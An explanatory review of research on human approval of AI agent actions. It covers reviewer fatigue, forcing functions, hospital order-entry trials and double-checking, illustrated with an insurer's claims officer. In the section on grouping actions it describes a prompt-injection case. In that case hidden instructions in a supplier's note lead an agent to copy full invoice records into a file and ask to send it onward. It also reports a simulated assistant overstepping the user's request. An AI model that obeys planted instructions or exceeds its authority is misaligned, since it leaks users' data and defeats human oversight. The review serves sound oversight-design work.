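Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For example, if chance alone would make pairs of raters agree 40% of the time, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed about 71% of the time. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers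 may disagree more or less, but an insurer should decide what it counts as dangerous before it adjusts any threshold.

### The assumed fatigue curve

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The finding that a middle setting is safest follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The curve also starts at 100%, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

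Some people don't tire in this way. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also became faster and raised fewer false alarms, as the share of women they recalled for tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

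If the claims officer's reliability held steady, as these experts' did, selection would do harm. At 95% reliability, she would catch 9.5 of the 10 dangerous actions by reviewing all 200, but only 7.6 by reviewing the 40. She probably isn't like them, since they are specialists who set their own pace and chose their own breaks. But the study shows that an employer can't just assume reviewers become less reliable as they review more actions.

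Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared longer and shorter lists of approval requests. Participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 approved or refused all 18. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven oversteps. The first group blocked 60% of the oversteps and the second 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shorter list saved about 22 seconds, but there was no sign that it improved judgement. This doesn't contradict Turan's model, since 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

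A proper test of the model would place requests known to be dangerous at random points in long queues of real ones. It would have to measure what share of the dangerous requests a fresh reviewer catches, when that share starts to fall, how fast it falls, where it levels off and how far a break restores it. It should also count the safe requests that reviewers wrongly reject. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% to 60%, the researchers would need about 80 dangerous requests early in the queue and 80 late. Dangerous requests would have to be rare, as they are at work, so the study would also need thousands of safe ones.

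### Irreversibility, harm and uncertainty

Even without a measured curve, the model can help select which actions need confirmation, because it estimates the expected cost of each request. Suppose the officer has answered 25 requests, and the next 30 include five wrong payments of £2,000 each. One more request now would lower her chance of catching each of the five by two percentage points, at an expected cost of 0.02 × 5 × £2,000 = £200. A £500 payment with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of only £50, so the software shouldn't ask her to confirm it. A £10,000 payment with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of £500, which justifies the interruption. If her reliability fell half as fast, the extra request would cost £100 and both decisions would stay the same.

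Irreversible losses matter most in this calculation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should limit how far an organisation automates an action, and ranks reversibility as the most important because an error that can be undone is only a setback. The others are the severity of the harm, the time available for review, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the action.

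*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler rule, under which an agent asks for confirmation if the chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible or the action costs more than a set budget. This is easy to program, but any one condition triggers a request. If an insurer's agent sent 300 acknowledgement letters a day, it would have to ask about every one because letters can't be unsent, even though a mistake in one would rarely matter. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by the harm that would remain avoids this problem, but the insurer then needs rough estimates of both.

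Making actions reversible may take less effort than asking users to confirm them. The insurer could hold payments for a day, and the agent could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action. When the software must ask, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that the request show whether the user could recover from a mistake.

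Uncertainty is harder to use, because it depends on a risk score that may be poor. Turan's scorer could catch every dangerous action only by also sending the reviewer nearly all the safe ones. The right response also depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is about whether an invoice adds up, the software should run a calculation. If it is about whether a policyholder meant to cancel one policy or both, the officer may know from a phone call, so it makes sense to ask her.

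*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a procedure in which software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. Broad categories are easy to maintain but delay safe actions, while very narrow ones need constant updating.

Letting people write the rules may not reduce the number of confirmation requests by much. A third group in Yan's experiment, 35 people, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing those decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. They blocked only 40% of all oversteps. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, because one overstep was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people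 in every group were willing to allow. But every request for private data was an overstep, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate requests, and only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated approvals, for example by offering to always allow messages to a familiar recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns, however, that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a real preference. A rule learned from a tired officer's approvals would make her least careful decisions permanent. The insurer could reduce this risk by first testing her on seeded errors in the same category, then having the software learn only from approvals she gives early in the day.

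### Grouping related actions

Judging actions one at a time can miss a danger in their sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

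Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
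| The same facts, with linked steps and a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

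Explaining the combined effect also took about twice as long as a short description. If the officer tires with time spent rather than with the number of requests, grouping saves her attention only when each group replaces more than two ordinary requests. A group of eight payments to one repair firm would do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends such batch review as one form of oversight.

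Grouping also means deciding how long the agent should work before it stops for a check. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, ten steps have only a 60% chance of all being right, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total time a user is expected to spend confirming results, finding and correcting errors, and waiting for the agent to redo the work. The model places checks more often where mistakes are likely or the work would take longer to redo. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with this schedule than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred it.

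The schedule suits work that the agent can redo, such as editing a photo or filling a shopping basket. It minimises time rather than harm, and it assumes that a person who checks will notice a mistake. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. An irreversible payment should therefore have its own check immediately before it, wherever the schedule puts the others.

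### Sampling the rest

Any selection rule will miss some dangerous actions, but the insurer can learn about them by checking a random sample of the actions that bypass the officer. In the worked example, 160 actions bypass the officer each day, and two of them are dangerous. If someone checks ten of these daily, one day's sample will rarely include a dangerous action, but 20 days of samples have a 92% chance of including at least one. If a careful reviewer finds no mistakes in 300 sampled actions, the true share of actions with mistakes is probably below 1%.

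Checking a sample also takes attention. If the ten extra actions went into the officer's queue of 40, her average reliability would fall from 95% to 88%, and she would catch about 7.2 dangerous actions instead of 7.6. It would be better to check the sample in a separate session. This is possible if the selection rules have already sent her every action that could do serious permanent harm, because mistakes in the other actions can wait a day for correction.

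Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, also propose keeping a record of everything the software handled alone, so that an auditor could later examine the decision not to ask. Their system, designed for a submarine crew, adjusts the number of requests to the crew's workload, which it estimates from signs such as the number of nearby vessels. A heavy workload raises the threshold only for low-value alerts. An insurer could similarly postpone minor requests in the week after a storm, when many claims arrive. Conklin and colleagues haven't tested whether such signs predict how well people review.

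### Deferring to a tiring expert

Turan's model builds on research into "learning to defer", in which software learns whether to decide a case itself or pass it to a person. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) gave each reviewer a fixed daily capacity and weighted some mistakes more heavily than others. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, their method reduced the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4%. The simulated analysts did not tire as they reviewed more cases within their daily limit.

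Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) added fatigue in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated expert improves briefly while warming up, then declines along an S-shaped curve, and each case the software passes to her brings the decline closer. The software therefore learns to save her for the cases where she is most useful. Averaged over different divisions of work between the expert and the software, its accuracy was 3 percentage points higher than the best competing method's on one set of images and 0.9 to 1.5 points higher on three others. When the expert stayed accurate, dividing the work was no better than giving it all to one of them.

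Zhang and colleagues checked their curve against a 1997 study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. The far larger study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such fall, so it is doubtful that the curve describes radiologists at work today.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe software that learns how a person's accuracy usually changes during a session, instead of assuming a curve in advance, and also tracks whether her recent answers were right. They replayed 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled photographs. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with software that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the person's usual pattern. In simulations, removing the information about recent answers lowered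 accuracy by at most 0.4 points as long as the person behaved as usual, but the loss was larger when her own accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

An insurer using this method would need to know how often the officer is right, which it could measure with seeded errors. It would also need to keep sending her some cases after a bad spell, because otherwise the software couldn't detect that she had recovered. A larger problem is that these systems let the software make the decision when the person is tired. That is sensible for labelling photographs, where the software may well be more accurate than the person. But if the software referred a £10,000 payment to the officer because it couldn't judge the claim, it still can't judge it when she is tired, so the payment should wait until she or a colleague is fresh.

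## Confirmation steps that make the operator reason

Once an insurer has chosen which payments need the claims officer's approval, it has to decide what she must do to approve one. It can let her just click "Approve", or it can add a cognitive forcing function, which requires more of her, such as stating her own answer first. Before researchers tried such steps on people working with AI, doctors used them to prevent misdiagnosis, in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

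| Step before approval | Mistake it should prevent | How it can become routine |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Adopting the AI's answer without forming a view | She enters a quick guess and changes it whenever the AI disagrees |
| Wait | Approving on a first impression | She reads her email until the button works |
| Write a reason | Making a decision she couldn't defend | She pastes "in line with policy" |
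| Re-enter key details | Acting on the wrong claim, amount or account | She copies the details from the request |
| Answer a question about the AI's assumptions | Accepting a well-written plan that rests on a false premise | She picks the first option on the list |

A confirmation step has to suit the mistake it is meant to catch. When an operator approves an insurance payment, retyping the account number can expose a wrong digit that thinking hard about the claim would miss, but it won't reveal that the claimant invented a burst pipe.

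### Deciding first or waiting

Most later work on forcing functions for AI advice starts from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing another.

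Some participants worked without AI, and some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had one of three forcing steps: they answered alone and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to press a button to see it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
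| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps cut over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers on the questions the AI got wrong. But nearly half of the answers to those questions still followed the AI's mistake, and people did far better on them with no AI. For the whole decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

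The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first is better than waiting. They may have worked similarly. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own guess during the 30 seconds and then compare it with the AI's answer, which amounts to deciding first without writing the answer down. A wait that starts after the AI's answer appears couldn't have this effect, although it could give people time to check the answer.

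People who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion may still abandon a correct answer. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 203 cases the participant was right alone and the AI was wrong, and the participant's second answer was wrong in 94 of them (46%). In 481 cases the participant was wrong alone and the AI was right, and the participant switched to the correct answer in 200 of them (42%). People gave up good answers about as readily as bad ones. All participants answered alone first, so the results might have been even worse without that step.

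### Checking with the AI's answer in view

An obvious remedy is to give people more time and better ways to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with two possible answers per question. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%.

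The freelancers' final answers were about 74% correct, so their research did not improve on accepting GPT-4's answers. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong and even when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

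A wrong answer can contain true statements, and each one that checks out may make the conclusion seem more reliable. Suppose the AI recommends refusing an insurance claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks. The claims officer opens the policy, finds the exclusion as the AI quoted it, and feels reassured. But the pipe burst overnight, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. This group got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others. The questions may have been too weak to help, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten more people did the research with no AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. However, ten people are too few to show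 that the AI held the others back.

In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people guessed the answers to four similar questions and then discussed each one with an older OpenAI model. Their own guesses were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Deciding first could do little to protect the judgement of people who knew so little about the subject. An experienced claims officer has more expertise to protect, provided she maintains it.

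Half of these participants also read arguments by the AI for both possible answers before the discussion, and they moved less towards the answer the AI favoured. Someone who began 50% confident in that answer would have ended about 74% confident, compared with 83% without the arguments. Participants who read the arguments were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Still, the result fits Srinivasan and Thomason's finding that a short case against the AI's answer can help. Showing an officer why the claim could go the other way may achieve more than telling her to check.

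### Questions about a plan's assumptions

An operator can question an agent's plan before the agent acts. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied what helps people notice mistakes in a plan by planting them in AI-written plans for office writing, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting.

In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one was padded with irrelevant steps. The other two were sound. Participants rated how ready each plan and draft was, completed their group's exercise, rated it again and wrote feedback. The groups had different exercises:

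- 45 people picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in proposing it, either by choosing from a list or in their own words.
- 50 people named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people did both exercises.
- 60 people just pressed "Proceed".

If a claims agent plans to pay for a new kitchen floor, a question about assumptions might be "Why does the plan skip an inspection?" The officer may then realise that the agent assumed the old floor was beyond repair. A what-if question would be "What happens if the builder's quote is too low?"

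People who considered the assumptions over-relied least, and people who considered what-if questions over-relied most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just pressed "Proceed". The experiment therefore favours questions about assumptions over what-if questions, but it doesn't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit, perhaps because it divided people's attention.

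The reported figures also contradict each other. In the main text, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. In the appendix, after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, they report that this group was the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for people who had no exercise. The appendix also reverses the order of the other groups, and shows people doing better on the flawed plans, not worse as in the main text. Most likely, the adjusted figures are percentages of wrong answers instead of right ones. Accuracy would then be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for people who had no exercise. That would be a substantial benefit, but it would be unwise to rely on it without a correction.

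Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. People who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than people who did only one, but they did not catch measurably more mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, but that difference was not significant. Of the 12 other people they interviewed, who had tried each exercise, six preferred the questions about assumptions and four preferred the what-if questions.

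Chen and colleagues also tested AI-written questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestion. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy, but showing people how confident the AI was did. With only 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the questions.

### Re-entering details in hospital ordering systems

Trials in the systems that doctors and nurses use to order drugs and tests have studied forced steps over months of real work. The software was ordinary, not AI, and most of the mistakes were the clinicians' own. The trials show how busy people respond to a forced step shift after shift, but not whether the step makes anyone defer less to an AI.

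Entering an order for the wrong patient is a common mistake in these systems. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and studied their 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, sex and age and clicked once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen opened. The third had no extra step.

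Adelman and colleagues detected mistakes by looking for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then re-entered for a different patient within the next ten minutes. Of the 223 such cases they checked, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. The measure misses the most dangerous mistakes, which are the ones nobody noticed at the time.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar step at a hospital in the Bronx, where clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth. NEJM Journal Watch reports that Green and colleagues worked with five emergency departments in New York City, where clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity after a 2.5-second delay. Columbia also describes a change that added no step. A neonatal unit replaced newborns' temporary names, such as "Babygirl Jackson", with names that included the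 mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson".

| Change | Comparison | Fall in wrong-patient orders | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm identity | Randomised | 16% | Not reported |
| Type initials, sex and age | Randomised | 40% | 6.6 s per session |
| Type initials and year of birth | Before and after | 35% | 6.2 s per session |
| Confirm after a 2.5-second delay | Before and after | 30% | About 3 s per order |
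| Distinctive names for newborns | Before and after | 36% | None |

The randomised comparison is the most convincing, because all three groups worked in the same hospital system over the same period. Typing the details reduced the odds of a mistake two and a half times as much as clicking to confirm them. This is good evidence that making people produce information works better than only showing it to them.

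The unit's names for newborns reduced wrong-patient orders about as much as retyping did, by making patients easier to tell apart rather than requiring extra effort. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, an analysis of more than 2.5 million orders, similarly found fewer wrong-patient orders for patients whose photograph appeared at the top of the record. Patients with photographs may have differed from those without, so the photographs may not explain the whole difference. Still, an insurer would do well to try displaying a changed bank account in bold before requiring anyone to retype the number.

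A clinician who types a patient's initials has a particular patient in mind and can notice that the record belongs to someone else. But a claims officer who copies an account number from the agent's request will also copy any mistake in it. If the insurer does use retyping, she should have to find the number in the policy file, so that the software can compare it with the request.

### Written reasons and hard stops

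Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested written justifications in a trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices. Antibiotics don't work against most coughs and colds, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In some of the practices, a clinician who prescribed an antibiotic for such an illness had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, a note in the record said that no justification was given. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more in these practices than in practices without any of the tested measures.

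The fall may have occurred because the clinicians thought harder about each prescription, or because they wanted to avoid leaving an embarrassing note where colleagues could read it. The possibility of embarrassment may itself be useful, since people are tempted to enter a stock phrase such as "in line with policy" in a box that nobody reads.

Clinicians had to give a reason only when they prescribed, and they prescribed less. An insurer could easily apply the same pressure in the wrong direction. If its officer has to give a reason whenever she overrules the AI but can agree with one click, she has an added incentive to agree. The insurer should require a reason for either decision, or only for approving a payment if a wrong payment would do the most harm.

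A stronger measure is a hard stop, which blocks an action that the software flags as dangerous. Strom and colleagues tested one on 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, 2010). The hard stop blocked nearly all attempts to combine the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can raise the risk of serious bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group.

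By the main measure this was a great success, but the trial ended early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The rule was usually right, but these patients were exceptions. A claims office that blocked every payment to a new bank account would stop some fraud, but it would also leave a family whose home had flooded without money for a hotel. Designers of hard stops therefore need to provide a fast way around them and count the justified actions they delay as well as the mistakes they prevent.

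### What the extra effort costs

Even a short confirmation step can take a lot of time for each mistake it prevents, because those mistakes are rare. Green and colleagues' delay took each physician about two minutes per shift. It cut wrong-patient orders from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, so preventing each one took an hour and a half of physicians' time. That time may be well spent if the mistake would have harmed a patient, but not if a nurse would have caught it anyway. In a claims office, a 30-second wait on each of forty claims a day would take 20 minutes.

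A less visible cost is that people may reject correct advice. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing steps made people much better on the questions the AI got wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. They must therefore have done worse on the others. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, people's accuracy on the rest was

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72 with explanations alone, and

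(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67 with a forcing step.

This five-point fall comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance, but it would matter a lot with a more accurate AI. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2 of the officer's 40 daily claims, and a forcing step changes her accuracy by the same amounts. Each day she would decide about 0.4 more of those 2 claims correctly, and about 1.9 fewer of the other 38. At these rates, the step improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. An insurer with a more accurate AI than that should reserve forcing steps for claims where a mistake is unusually likely or costly, or for times when the officer's trust in the AI is high, as Srinivasan and Thomason did with their ten-second pause.

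Participants in the experiment found the forcing designs slightly more complex than simple explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but were nearly as willing to use them often. However, the more people liked and trusted the system they used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore choose the one that protects them least from the AI's mistakes. But it can't ignore their preferences, because people look for ways to avoid steps they dislike.

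The benefit may also be uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high, but only from 3% to 6% among those who scored low. They conclude that the steps mostly help people already inclined to think. Both groups improved more on the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low one. The steps seem to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, while the high group was better at working out the rest of the answer.

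Experience with AI may matter too. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their rating of a plan after the exercise. The evidence is borderline, and some of them may have rated the plan correctly to begin with. But if the pattern holds, forcing steps would have the least effect on the people who use AI most.

### How long the benefit lasts

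None of the experiments with AI could show whether a forcing step still works on its thousandth use. Participants spent 15 minutes on average in the one by Buçinca and colleagues and about an hour in the one by Ghosh and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers worked for weeks, but the checking questions didn't help them, so there was no benefit to track over time. Deciding first may also protect people less over time, because Glickman and Sharot found that first answers can drift.

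The hospital results suggest that a confirmation step can keep working over time. Adelman and colleagues' trial ran for about seven months, but they report one average for the whole period, so it can't show whether the effect faded. After Green and colleagues introduced their delay, wrong-patient orders were 30% below the original rate at first and still 25% below it two years later, according to The Hospitalist. The effect weakened only modestly, although other changes in the hospitals over those two years could have hidden a larger decline.

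People get quicker at these steps. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians in the Bronx who knew the system well took 4.0 seconds to retype a patient's details, compared with 6.2 seconds overall. They may have become faster typists or begun to copy the details without thinking. Timing alone can't distinguish the two, but the insurer could by occasionally planting a wrong account number.

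The benefits of a confirmation step may fade once the step is removed. In the antibiotic trial, one group of clinicians had to write justifications for 18 months. A year after the requirement ended, their rate of inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2%, as Medical Xpress (2017) reports. In practices that had never had any of the trial's measures, the rate had fallen from 14% to 12%. Most of the benefit had therefore disappeared, with the gap between the two groups shrinking from about 8 percentage points to 2. Clinicians who had instead received regular comparisons with their peers kept more of their improvement, and their rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, suggested that clinics might keep the measures permanently.

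## Confirmation by a second person, and what EU law requires

If an insurer doubts that one claims officer will keep reading carefully, it can have a colleague also approve the largest payments. Airlines, hospitals and breast-screening clinics use pairs for the same reason. The second person helps less when both people tend to miss the same mistakes.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose each officer misses 20% of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. More generally, if each officer misses a share p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

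share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that one officer's misses are unrelated to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same payments. With a correlation of 0.5, both officers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% of wrong payments. The second officer then stops 8 of every 100 wrong payments, half the 16 she would stop with a correlation of 0.

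The officers' errors will be somewhat correlated even if they never speak, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose that 100 payments are wrong, 80 of them obviously and 20 subtly. If each officer, working separately, misses 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones, each misses 20 in all, and about 13 payments get past both.

An AI system can raise the correlation further. If both officers read the same fluent summary that calls a builder's quote "standard for the area", both may skip the same check. The second officer may also see that her colleague has approved the payment and look for reasons to agree.

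Relying on each other also makes each officer less careful. If each misses 35% instead of 20%, together they will miss about 12%, even if their misses are independent. Each would have to miss about 45% before the pair did no better than one careful officer, so a second check can still help when both are much less careful. It helps less if both neglect the same thing, for example because each assumes that the other opens the attachments.

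The insurer must also decide what happens when the officers disagree. If each officer wrongly rejects 4% of sound payments, and either can block a payment, two officers judging independently will block nearly 8% of sound payments. Requiring both to object almost eliminates wrongful rejections, but the pair then stops only 64% of wrong payments, fewer than one officer alone. Sending disagreements to a third person avoids both problems but takes more work.

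### Two-person crews

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied whether a crew resists automation bias better than one person. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, first describes how an automated aid affects people working alone. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The students with the aid still performed better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84.

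The crew experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the display and solved multiplication problems. Skitka told everyone that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.9 of the unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the wrong instructions. The pairs did not do significantly better on either measure. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reports the same result.

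A study of this size could easily fail to detect a small benefit, but it had roughly a 90% chance of detecting the benefit expected from truly independent checking. If one person misses 31% of unannounced events, two people checking independently should both miss about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six instead of 1.9.

The setup made the two students in each pair less independent, because both watched the same display and received the same announcements, and the second had sums to do. They were also not pilots. A companion study at NASA found that crews of real pilots made these errors too, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

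### When someone else has already looked

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested whether social loafing weakens double inspection. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare letter E among Fs. They had to move a small window over each image to bring parts of it into focus, so Cymek could record how much they inspected and for how long.

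In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second member of a pair, and partners could not see each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets. First inspectors found 50% and second inspectors 46%, so there was no sign of loafing. Together, the pairs found 71%, close to the 73% expected if the two inspectors' misses were independent. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per pair over the whole session compared with 1.6 for someone working alone.

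In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks, which were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and missing for the rest, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last quarter they found 34% of the targets, against 36% for people working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

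Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors and found that these pairs did about as well as those in the first experiment, finding 67% of the targets in the last quarter. But that comparison makes the design with visible marks look better than it is. The second inspectors never saw their partners' real marks, so a partner's oversights couldn't lead them to overlook the same targets. In a claims office, where the second officer sees the first one's real decision, the two officers' errors could be more strongly correlated.

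Other experiments that Cymek reviews found stronger effects. In a simulated chemical plant, where people had three tasks at once, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings cut back their own checking substantially, while those who couldn't see the ratings did not. In a study of proofreading, people spent less time on a document and missed more errors if a highly reliable colleague had reviewed it first, but not if the colleague was less reliable. A second officer may therefore add less when the first is more reliable. In one study where two people monitored automation at the same time, together they checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone.

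Hospitals often have two nurses work out a dose of medication one after the other. Cymek cites interview studies in which double-checking doses risked reducing responsibility and effort. Staff could neglect the check under time pressure, or defer to a colleague with more authority. Interviews are a good way to discover such problems, but they can't show how many wrong doses the second nurse catches. A senior nurse's answer is likely to strongly influence a junior nurse, so it would make sense for the second nurse to calculate the dose before seeing the first result.

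### Checking after a machine

People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others had watched a robot arm at work, believed it had already inspected their boards, and could see its marks. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the five it missed were all in the last quarter of the task.

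Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while those who followed the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. An employer who tracked inspection time or the area inspected would not have detected the problem.

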